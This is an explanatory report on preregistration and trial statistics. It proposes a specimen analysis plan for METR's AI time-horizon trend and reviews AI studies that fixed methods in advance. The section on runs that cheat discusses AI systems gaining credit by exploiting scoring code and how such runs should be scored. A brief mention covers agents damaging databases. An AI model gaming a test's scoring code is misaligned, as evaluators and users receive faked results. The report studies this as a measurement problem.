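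The trials on their list also changed in what they measured. By a rough sorting, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an intermediate measure as their primary outcome, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Treatments usually affect such measures more easily than they prevent deaths and heart attacks. But among the trials that counted deaths, strokes and similar events, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in measures explains little of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot conclude that registration caused the fall in successes.

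Null results can also become more common without any change in registration rules. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals between 2010 and 2025, when registration was already standard. Null primary outcomes rose from 3 of 5 trials in the first six years to 9 of 12 in the last five, while the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a field's success rate can fall while its trials get bigger.

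Psychology has a stricter form of registration, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

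The 96% success rate is suspicious even without the comparison. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at most about 80% of them should succeed, even if all their hypotheses are true. So unless nearly every study has a much higher chance of detection and nearly every hypothesis is true, some failures must be going unpublished or being turned into successes by changes to the analysis. Registered reports stop journals from rejecting null results and authors from adjusting an analysis until it works, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes, and Scheel and colleagues attribute the gap to either or both. Researchers may also choose the format for claims they already doubt, which would lower its success rate even if publication and analysis practices were the same.

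A fairer comparison would pair each registered report with an ordinary paper on a similar question. O'Mahony (2023) set out to build a database of such pairs in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. O'Mahony noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether registered reports reduce bias.

### Departures from the plan

Both comparisons assume that researchers did what they had registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption in medicine, where many countries legally require registration. It took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015 and compared each paper with the plan or register entry that predated the trial. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets investigators change their outcomes if they declare the change.

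The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 unplanned outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had a discrepancy that broke the standard.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 80% after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results.

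COMPare measured compliance, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately gave no opinion on whether a switch would lead to clinical harm. A paper whose only fault was one undeclared secondary outcome would have counted among the 58. For evidence that switching biases results, they summarise a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined how switching affected statistical significance and found that it favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes that investigators had measured.

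Psychologists did little better at first. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the 23 papers that received a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the papers' 38 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan had too little detail to check. Six of those seven contained no statistical analysis.

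For the other 27, they compared the plan with the paper on six points, including the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. Two studies followed the plan throughout. One departed from it and disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion rules (12).

Many departures from the plans were trivial and easy to disclose. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so in its paper. Another excluded four participants for a reason not in its plan, disclosed this, and reported that including them changed nothing. An undisclosed new exclusion rule is more worrying, because registration is meant to prevent such late choices. Claesen and colleagues did not test whether the undisclosed changes altered any conclusion. They also studied the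 first users of a new practice at one journal, and later users may have learned from them. Where the wording left reasonable doubt, they recorded no departure, so their count is more likely too low than too high.

If researchers routinely depart from their plans, as the two audits suggest, registration cannot have reduced false positives in the heart trials by making researchers follow those plans. It may have worked there because Kaplan and Irvin recalculated the result for each trial's primary outcome instead of relying on the paper's account. In COMPare, too, primary outcomes were reported as planned much more often than secondary ones. A group that publicly commits to one headline figure would struggle to replace it unnoticed, but it could easily change the many smaller decisions behind it.

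### What a plan cannot repair

Critics of preregistration make the more basic objection that a plan can be specific, public and faithfully followed but still describe a bad study. A dated record fixes which test the researchers run, but it doesn't ensure that their questionnaire measures what they think it measures or that their model resembles the process that produced the data. Andrew Gelman, in a 2024 comment on a colleague's blog post, called preregistration one of many tools that can improve good science but "don't turn bad science into good science". He made the same point about Bayesian inference, the subject of one of his books. He worries that reformers have promoted preregistration as a set of steps that lets people do solid science without rethinking the weak theory and measurement that led to the replication crisis.

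Gelman also gave the defenders' usual reply, that preregistration is a tool for a specific problem and nobody intended it to fix science alone. He accepted this but maintained that many people remain confused about it. The two positions are compatible because a plan can restore the nominal error rate, which depends on how researchers choose an analysis, without ensuring that the analysis answers the question. For example, freezing METR's fitting program in advance would have preserved its regularization error.

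Researchers still disagree about how much of the trouble in a field comes from selection and how much from poor measurement and theory. Gelman thinks preregistration indirectly helps with poor measurement and theory, because it makes impressive results harder to get from a sloppy study and so removes a reason to run one. This effect on incentives is plausible, but neither the registered reports nor the heart trials tested it.

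A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to offer direct evidence. John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects using confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and open methods. Replications succeeded 86% of the time, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier replication projects. They concluded that these practices deserved confidence. The Center for Open Science, a leading promoter of preregistration whose executive director co-wrote the paper, announced it under the headline "The reforms are working".

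The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. In the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the journal objected that the paper misstated the hypotheses the project had been designed to test and that its reporting was incomplete. The journal also found that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses when they already knew the data, and that they had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although they said they had.

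Bak-Coleman and Devezer had already shown, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, that replicability was not the outcome the project originally set out to study. It began as a test of the decline effect, the idea that a finding gets weaker as scientists keep studying it. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the post on which Gelman commented, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the case for the journal. She looked for the preregistrations that the paper said existed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. She also found that the paper sometimes treated the pilots as the "original discoveries" and sometimes treated the later confirmatory studies that way, and she could not see how its claim of high replicability held up given this inconsistency. Before publication, two reviewers had complained about the missing details on the pilots. A reader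 of her post pointed to a statement in which the authors seemed to contest at least some of the objections.

This case supports the critics of preregistration because even a perfect plan would not have let the study show what its authors claimed. Every laboratory used the whole set of practices, so there was no comparison group without them. The case also supports the defenders, because outsiders caught the problem by reading the project's registered documents. In March 2024 the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog found in the public files a plan for analysing the replications but none for the paper's causal claims. *An own-goal in replication science*, whose author generally trusts replications more than preregistration, likewise credits the registration with revealing that the project had begun as something else. Without dated documents, the change of aim would have been very hard to prove.

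The retraction removed the best-known direct evidence that a package of reforms raises replicability. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the most recent large measurement of replicability. Researchers tried to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, with samples large enough to detect almost any effect of the original size. They found a significant result in the same direction for 151 claims, or 55%, which provides a baseline but does not show whether preregistration works.

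### Where registration worked

The clearest comparison between strong and weak plans comes from economics. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. A test statistic is roughly an estimate divided by its standard error, and it usually counts as significant above 1.96. If researchers adjust their analyses until their results are significant, too many test statistics will fall just above 1.96 and too few just below it.

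Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the test statistics of preregistered and other studies, but preregistered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. They suggest that many registrations contain no analysis plan, or one too vague to limit what researchers do once they have data. Claesen and colleagues likewise had to discard plans with too little detail. The comparison cannot rule out that economists who write complete plans are simply more careful. But careful economists presumably also register more often, and registration alone made no visible difference.

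A detailed plan helps only if someone reads it. *Psychological Science* awarded its badges without reviewing the plans. Any journal editor could have consulted the registers that COMPare used, but the journals had not made these checks. Checking one trial took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours, far less work than running it. In a registered report, reviewers examine the plan before the study begins, when a vague exclusion rule is still easy to fix. The review also gives editors a reason to compare the finished paper with the plan they approved. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of that review from the effect of guaranteed publication, so the 44% in Scheel and colleagues' sample cannot be attributed to outside checking alone.

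The remaining condition is that the data should not yet exist. Many of the heart trials from before 2000 are in the American register, but their investigators entered them after publishing the results, too late for registration to constrain anything. Claesen and colleagues planned to record whether psychologists registered their plans during or after data collection, but found this infeasible. Gelman and Loken, who study elections and public opinion, wrote in 2013 that preregistration would be "close to meaningless" for public data that they knew well and that other researchers had already studied many times. They thought it made more sense in psychology, where collecting new data is fairly easy, and suggested running each psychology study twice, first to explore and then under a plan fixed in advance.

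A capability trend is partly like the election data and partly like the psychology experiment. METR and its readers already know the results for the systems on the chart, so a plan written now would protect only the results for systems added later.

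## What would an analysis plan for a capability trend have to fix?

Suppose METR registered a plan on 1 January 2027 for the leading systems that developers release over the following two years. Drug companies write a document like this for their trials, called the statistical analysis plan. Under ICH E9, an international guideline from 1998, the plan describes the analysis in more technical detail than the trial's protocol, and the company completes it before learning which patients received the drug. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of a later addendum, adds that the detail should let a third party replicate the analysis precisely.

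An analysis plan for METR's trend might contain the clauses below. METR could defend a different choice in nearly every clause, as long as it made that choice before it had the results.

### The quantity to estimate

> The *estimand* is the doubling time of the 50% time horizon among leading AI systems released in 2027 and 2028. The tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the working time a skilled professional who is new to the project needs to complete it.

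In a drug trial, the estimand specifies the treatments being compared, the patients, the variable measured in each patient, and the summary across patients, such as a difference in averages. For a time horizon, the treatment is an AI system with its scaffold and computing budget, the patients are tasks, the variable is a pass or a fail, and the summary is the 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's definition covers these parts for a single system. For a trend, the estimand must also specify a population of systems and a summary across them, the slope.

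If METR had registered its estimand, it would have had to report the new task suite in its January 2026 revision as a separate series. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and the better suite justified a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of tasks, but a reader could easily take the drop as evidence that AI progress had sped up.

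The FDA wants researchers to define the question first, then the estimand, and only then choose the data and the method. METR partly reversed this order. It assembled its suite from two existing collections and a set of new short tasks, and it wrote in January that updating the suite had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

### Which systems count, and with what help

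> *Systems.* METR will measure the flagship model of each of six named developers within 60 days of its public release, in the version the public can use. It will publish a list of the models it misses, with reasons.

METR currently says that it may skip releases, that it prioritizes models whose evaluation bears on the risks of autonomous AI, and that it sometimes measures a model out of curiosity. In January it re-measured 14 of its 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. These are sensible reasons, but anyone who disputes the slope can still attribute it to the missing models. A published list of the unmeasured models would let critics calculate how high or low their time horizons would have to be to change the result.

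The phrase "the version that the public can use" also specifies which version of a model to count. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint, which Barry noted in a forum comment seems notably less capable than the version Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Plotting the early version's score at the later version's release date would make progress look slower than it was.

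The clause selects flagship models by a criterion other than their measured horizon. If METR admitted only systems that set a new record on its own test, it would tend to admit those whose measurements were high by chance.

> For elicitation, METR will try two named scaffolds on its development tasks, spend at most five working days on adjustments, and keep the scaffold that scores better there. An appendix lists the token and time limits for each task. Each system will attempt each task six times. METR will repeat a run only if the logs show a fault in its own servers or the developer's service, and staff will decide this before seeing the score.

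In January METR also moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The doubling time calculated from these two models alone, which came out 504 days apart, is 135 days with Vivaria and 106 with Inspect. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the later model gives 113 and 102. Much of this difference is probably chance, since all the intervals are wide, but METR found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. An elicitation clause would require a group that changes software midway through a trend to re-measure the earlier systems.

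Few published results include enough detail to check such a clause. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the limit on output length.

The number of attempts per task matters less for precision, because a given system always passes or always fails many of the tasks. METR's descriptions of this number differ, though. Its current page gives six runs per task, while METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives "typically 8", with some variation. The rule for restarting runs matters more. Test servers often break and METR often has to restart runs, and if staff looked harder for faults behind surprising failures than behind surprising passes, the reruns would raise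 the score.

### Runs that cheat

> *Cheating.* A run counts as a failure if the system gains credit by exploiting the scoring code. If METR can close the loophole, it will rerun the task and report a second horizon based on the new runs.

Cheating is similar to what trial statisticians call an intercurrent event, which happens after treatment begins and changes what a measurement means, as when a patient switches to another drug. The FDA describes five ways of handling intercurrent events, and each has a counterpart for cheating.

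| Strategy | In a trial | For a run that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result regardless of the event | Keep the recorded score, so a successful cheat is a pass |
| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome | Count the run as a fail |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the event had not happened | Close the loophole and run the task again |
| While on treatment | Use results from before the event | Score the work done before the cheating began |
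| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event | Use only tasks on which the system would never cheat |

These strategies estimate different quantities, so data cannot show which is correct. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far apart because each used a different scoring rule. The specimen clause uses the composite strategy for the headline figure because a user who gets a faked result has not had the task done. The second figure uses the hypothetical strategy, which is realistic here because a user could also close the loophole.

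Deleting the runs that cheat is a different calculation from the principal stratum strategy, though the two look similar. The FDA warns against confusing patients who would have an event with those who happened to have it. If a system mostly cheats on tasks it cannot solve honestly, deleting those runs removes its failures and leaves it with an easier set of tasks than other systems have.

A plan could also hide from METR's reviewers which system produced a suspicious run and how re-scoring it would change the horizon.

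The attempts clause allows a repeat when a server crash stops a run, because the FDA treats results that researchers failed to collect as missing data. A run that stops when the system runs out of tokens should count, since it shows how the system performs under that budget.

### Human times, weights and the curve

> *Human times.* Every task longer than four hours needs at least two successful timed attempts. A failed attempt counts as taking longer than the time the person spent before stopping. METR will fix all times before any AI system attempts the task.

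Barry's estimates of measurement error show why the clause calls for timed attempts. On a natural-log scale, the error has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one successful attempt and 1.05 for one expert estimate. Because precision depends on the square of these numbers, it takes almost two estimates to match one timed success. Four successes reduce the standard deviation to 0.39, or roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

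Counting failures as "longer than" times is a form of survival analysis. Rein thought METR had too few attempts to support it, so adopting it means paying for more attempts. METR estimates the length of any task that nobody completes, so its hardest tasks tend to have the least reliable times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. A plan could include a simple check for such reversals.

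The clause's last sentence is about timing. In January METR changed the human times for 26 existing tasks when it already had the AI results for the old suite. It had good reasons, and many definitions had changed too, but an outsider cannot rule out that the results influenced the new times.

> *Weights and curve.* Each task's weight is proportional to one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. METR will fit a logistic curve with one slope for all systems, fixed at the value estimated from systems released before 2027. If a horizon is above the range the suite can measure, METR will report it as "at least" the upper limit of that range.

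The suite has about 80 families of related tasks, with between 1 and 20 tasks each. Under the square-root rule, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It would count as 16 if every task had equal weight, and as one if every family had equal weight. All three rules are reasonable, so the plan should fix one before the group sees which family a new system is good at.

Results from existing systems can legitimately guide the choice of curve, because the plan governs only new systems. The clause uses the shared slope that did best in Barry's tests. Re-estimating that slope after each release would slightly change the horizons of all the older systems. Fixing it in advance prevents this and makes the 80% horizon a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, so both give the same doubling time. That would end arguments about which horizon to use, but it would hide any real change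 in how reliably systems do easy tasks.

A time horizon can't be estimated for a system that passes no tasks. When the HCAST contributor repeated METR's analysis using only private tasks, they had to drop GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which had never passed one. When a system passes nearly every task, only a lower limit on its horizon can be estimated, such as "at least 16 hours". Treating that value as exactly 16 hours will flatten the trend line, so the fitting method has to handle it as a lower limit.

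### The headline figure and the checks on it

> The headline figure will be the doubling time, with a 95% confidence interval, from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date for all systems released in 2027 and 2028. METR will publish it on 1 March 2029. Sensitivity analyses will recalculate the figure with a separate slope for each system, with a curve that allows occasional failures on easy tasks, and with a correction for errors in human times.

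The FDA uses the term sensitivity analysis only for calculations that aim at the same estimand under different assumptions. All three checks in the clause are sensitivity analyses in this sense. Using only private tasks or choosing an 80% success rate changes the estimand. Moving the starting year does too, so METR's doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 are estimates of three different quantities. The one to use depends on whether the reader wants the long-run average or the recent rate.

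This distinction would shorten many arguments over METR's chart. Critics could fairly demand that the headline result hold up in every sensitivity analysis. Those who preferred another estimand would have to argue that it served readers better, and getting a different doubling time from it would not by itself show that METR had made a mistake.

The shape of the fitted trend depends on the time window. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, and a commenter on the post argued that some of them would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. A plan confined to two years of new systems could not use that evidence, and its estimate would have a wide confidence interval for most of the period.

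### Looking after every release

METR would not wait until 2029 to publish, and readers would want to know much sooner whether progress had sped up. A clause on interim results has to deal with a problem that medical statisticians have studied since the 1950s.

Suppose the plan gives a baseline doubling time of 120 days, and after each release METR tests at the 5% level whether the new systems depart from it. If the true rate never changes, ten tests on separate data would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. METR's tests would overlap, because each includes the data from the last, so false alarms would be less frequent but still common. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, reports a simulation of 10,000 trials of a useless treatment, with a test after each of ten equal groups of patients, in which 19% of the trials gave a false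 alarm.

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the false-alarm rates for repeated looks at the data in 1969. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* quotes their figures of 14.2% for five looks and 37.4% for 100. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a short table McPherson later gave doctors, in which ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the reporting standard for trials, gives 19% for five looks, which seems to be a mistake. These rates are for tests that look for changes in either direction, so about half of the false alarms would be false reports of acceleration.

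The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Dividing 5% by ten gives a threshold of 0.5%, which is safe but stricter than necessary because the tests overlap. The exact threshold for ten equally spaced looks is about 1.06%, which brought the false-alarm rate in the textbook's simulation back down to 5%.

A fixed threshold requires knowing the number of looks, and METR cannot know how many flagship models will appear by 2029. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a solution that they developed after a heart trial whose monitoring board had not met at the evenly spaced points that its method assumed. The researchers choose a function α(t) that sets how much of the 5% they may have used once they hold a fraction t of the planned information. It starts at zero and reaches 5% at t = 1. At each look they set the threshold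 so that the chance of a first false alarm at that look equals the increase in α(t) since the last one. Two common choices, named after the statisticians whose fixed thresholds they imitate, are

Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the function has to be fixed in advance, because the researchers can recalculate the threshold if a look comes early or late. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, a first look planned for a third of the data takes place at 38%, and its threshold changes from 2.26% to 2.53%.

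For a trial, t is simply the share of patients or deaths so far. For a slope it grows more slowly, because a short run of dates says little about a rate. With n evenly spaced and equally precise systems, the information about the slope is proportional to n(n² − 1). If METR expected ten systems in two years, the allowance would accumulate like this:

| Systems measured | Share of information | Pocock type, used so far | O'Brien–Fleming type, used so far |
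|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.9% | almost 0 |
| 6 | 21% | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 34% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 51% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 73% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

After half the releases, METR would have only an eighth of the information it needs. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* likewise argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over short periods. It points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable than GPT-4, released 15 months earlier, but that their confidence intervals overlap substantially. Successive tests of a slope also share less information than the tests in the textbook simulation, so ten unadjusted looks would raise a false alarm more than 19% of the time.

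> *Change of trend.* METR will test whether growth differs from the registered baseline after adding each system in order of release, using a Pocock-type spending function with a total false-positive allowance of 5%. It will announce a change only if the test crosses the threshold.

An O'Brien–Fleming function would make an announcement almost impossible in the first year. Trial designers like it because it requires few extra patients. For example, a kidney trial with three planned looks needed 560 patients instead of 546 (*Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*). Ten looks with Pocock's thresholds require more, raising the maximum from 168 patients to 220 in one textbook example. But METR measures the trend partly to give warning, so a slow alarm is also a problem. METR could reasonably choose an allowance of 10%, or set a lower bar for acceleration than for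 a slowdown. DeMets and Lan similarly ask whether trials should have the same standard for showing harm as for showing benefit.

The method fails if the results influence when the analyses are done. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that a determined attempt to abuse the system by choosing when to look could double the error rate, though ordinary attempts made little difference. The clause therefore requires METR to take systems in order of release, so that it could not rush out the measurement of a model that looked impressive.

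Early alarms also overstate the size of an effect. In another simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. An announcement of faster growth would probably overstate the new rate in the same way. Unlike a trial that has stopped, METR keeps measuring, so it could announce the change first and give its size in the final report.

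In medicine, an independent monitoring board usually looks at interim results. The heart trial that prompted DeMets and Lan's method compared a beta blocker with a placebo in 3,837 patients, and its board planned seven reviews. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82, above the stopping threshold of 2.23. The board treated the threshold as a guide and discussed at length whether to stop, partly because stopping would leave open whether the drug still helped after five years. It then ended the trial almost a year early.

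A board for METR's trend would need a few statisticians and evaluation specialists who have no part in the measurements. It could hold the interim doubling times, approve changes to the plan without seeing how they affected the result, and decide when the evidence justified an announcement. It could not keep the interim results from the public as a clinical trial board does, because METR publishes each horizon when it is ready and anyone can fit a trend line to the published data.

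### Freezing the program and correcting it

> *Code.* METR will publish the fitting program, the versions of the software it relies on, and a hash of the whole package. The program must first recover known answers from simulated data. If METR later finds an error, it will publish the old and corrected figures side by side for every system.

For the simulated test, METR would invent systems with known horizons, such as five minutes, one hour and twelve hours. It would randomly generate their passes and fails on the real task lengths, run the results through the program, and repeat this many times. The average estimates should be close to the true horizons. This test would probably have exposed the regularization error. If the logistic curve generated the data, the test cannot show that the curve is wrong, so it should include systems that sometimes fail very easy tasks.

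Clinical trials already test their analysis plans by simulation. *The ORVAC trial*, a study of an extra dose of rotavirus vaccine in Australian Indigenous infants, used simulation to choose the thresholds for its interim and final analyses. The published false-positive rates for 24 scenarios in which the vaccine had no effect were all between 2.8% and 4.3%.

The plan also has to define what counts as an error, because otherwise a group could call any change a correction. Suppose the plan tells METR to find the curve that makes the observed results most probable, but METR's program adds a penalty. That is an error, and METR should correct it at once. If the plan includes the penalty and METR later decides it is a bad idea, removing it is a change of method and should wait for the next plan or go through an amendment.

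METR already follows part of the rule. It dates its corrections on a public list, and it published comparisons of old and new figures after both the January revision and the March fix. But publishing both figures doesn't help find errors that nobody looks for, so a plan could require the same checks on every system, whatever its score.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), a study of how often AI agents damage the databases they work on, used a stricter rule. A model lost its held-out status if Khurdi repaired the test software after the model had run. METR might struggle to follow this rule because it often has to fix tasks and restart runs. A milder version would let the model keep its status if someone who had not seen its scores approved the repair.

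### What the plan cannot anticipate

Some clauses will have gaps. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people could not easily split up, and sets its budget limits for a single agent. A product that assigns hundreds of cooperating agents to one problem would fit both the definition and the budget poorly. New ways of cheating are also hard to describe before a reviewer finds them, and a clause about exploiting the scoring code might not cover a system that gets help from outside the test.

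> *Amendments.* METR may amend the plan by publishing a dated change, with reasons, before anyone has seen the affected system's scores. If the scores revealed the problem, METR will report the headline with and without the amendment and label that system's result exploratory. A run that the plan does not cover counts as a failure until METR amends the plan.

This again follows trial practice. According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, E9(R1) requires a sponsor who changes the estimand to amend the protocol. Even that framework still needs interpretation. The addendum became final in November 2019, and in December 2025 *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, by Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, listed topics that still required clarification.

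The default in the last sentence of the clause would understate what some new kinds of system can do. Its advantage is that METR would have to argue publicly for every exception. METR could also keep publishing the doubling time under the original plan, so readers could see how much the amendments had changed it.

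## What has happened when AI researchers committed in advance?

Several AI research teams have fixed their hypotheses, code or pass marks before seeing results, then published what happened. Most compared models at a single point in time and did not estimate a trend. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tests most directly whether preregistration stops false results. In it, Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah deliberately tried to produce such results.

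### Registering for the next model

Researchers in many fields now use language models to label data and then run statistical tests on the labels. Thomas and colleagues describe a nutrition researcher who wants to show that a programme makes people eat less. The researcher asks a model to judge food diaries and finds no effect, then rewords the instructions, changes a setting, and continues until one version gives a significant result.

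Ordinary registration would not prevent this. A researcher can test a model already on sale before filing a plan, find a version of the plan that works, and then register that version. The timestamp would be genuine, and anyone who reran the registered version on the same model would probably get the same false result.

The remedy has four steps. The researcher uses current models to settle the prompts, settings and statistics, then registers them with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then waits for a qualifying model and runs the registered analysis on the first one that appears.

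An outsider must be able to tell from the rule whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise, the researcher could reject an inconvenient model as unsuitable. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark score or the share of unusable answers. They also want the plan to cover what happens when a company launches a new family. They registered their own rule on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. It admitted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but excluded small and special-purpose versions and any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time.

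The team used two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models had to say whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day has fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the examples, the randomness of the output and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. Each combination of model and configuration that produced a false effect counted as a successful hack.

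| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% by AI | 50% lower on second day |
| Result that counts as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Hacks, across 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Hacks that failed on Grok 4.20, the registered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Hacks as a share of all usable results | 12% | 24% |

The food-diary figure is less impressive than it looks because the threshold is low. Coin flips would produce 53 or more out of 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose the threshold to detect shifts of about three points, and they note that a conventional one-sided test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 usable results reached that level. A configuration that had just hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all configurations. Success on one model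 therefore barely predicted success on the next, which suggests that most of these hacks were luck. Registration is supposed to stop people from reporting lucky results, so the protocol worked, but the experiment was an easy test of it.

On the peer reviews, which were a harder test, a configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 12%. Batching had a systematic effect that persisted through two releases. Showing a model ten reviews at once produced false AI labels in Gemini 3 Flash, then in Claude Opus 4.6, and then in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI.

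For a capability trend, this difference matters more than the overall success rate. If METR chose a curve that happened to fit this year's models, the next release would probably not fit it. But testing on new releases would not catch an analysis that overestimates every new model, and it would not have caught METR's regularization error, which raised the horizons of the strongest systems.

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether a determined cheat could get round the protocol. Cheating by choosing the configuration with the strongest false effect on the current model, or the one that had worked most often on all models so far, still failed at least 60% of the time. With the plan restricted to one company's models, cheating still failed at least 50% of the time, although some of these groups of models were very small. When the team built a real effect into the food diaries, a run on the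 next model detected it about as often as a second run on the original model.

Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration date could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search would have found one. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next eligible model.

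Thomas and colleagues could count false results because they knew the right answers. A group that estimates a trend can copy the rule, but it can't repeat the experiment because nobody knows the true doubling time. METR could show that it had followed its plan, but it could not calculate how many errors the plan had prevented. Each new model also adds only one point to a trend, so the eligibility rule has to cover a whole series of releases.

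METR sometimes tests models before their public release, so to count as preregistered, its analysis plan would have to predate its own first access to a model, not just the release.

### A price trend with its method fixed in advance

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast the price of using AI models has fallen, using a main method specified in advance. An index that follows each model's own price per token (a unit of text) fell by only about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms) from January 2025 to July 2026, because sellers seldom reprice existing models. Most of the improvement comes from new models that offer more capability at a similar price.

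Zhu regressed price on month and a capability score that combines results from 64 benchmarks, so the month effects give the change in price at a fixed level of capability. This adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline comes from adjusting for capability.

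Zhu runs the regression on a rolling window of consecutive months and joins the results into one series. The method assumes that buyers pay a constant premium for extra capability within each window. The index rises with a seven-month window but falls with the thirteen-month window that Zhu had specified in advance. A researcher who chose the window after seeing both results could have reported either that AI was getting more expensive or that it was getting cheaper.

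The rule determined which of the two results would be the headline, and this removed the suspicion that Zhu had chosen the window for the sign of its result. The rule did not show which window is better, and a reader who thinks that the premium for capability changes quickly still has a reason to prefer the shorter one.
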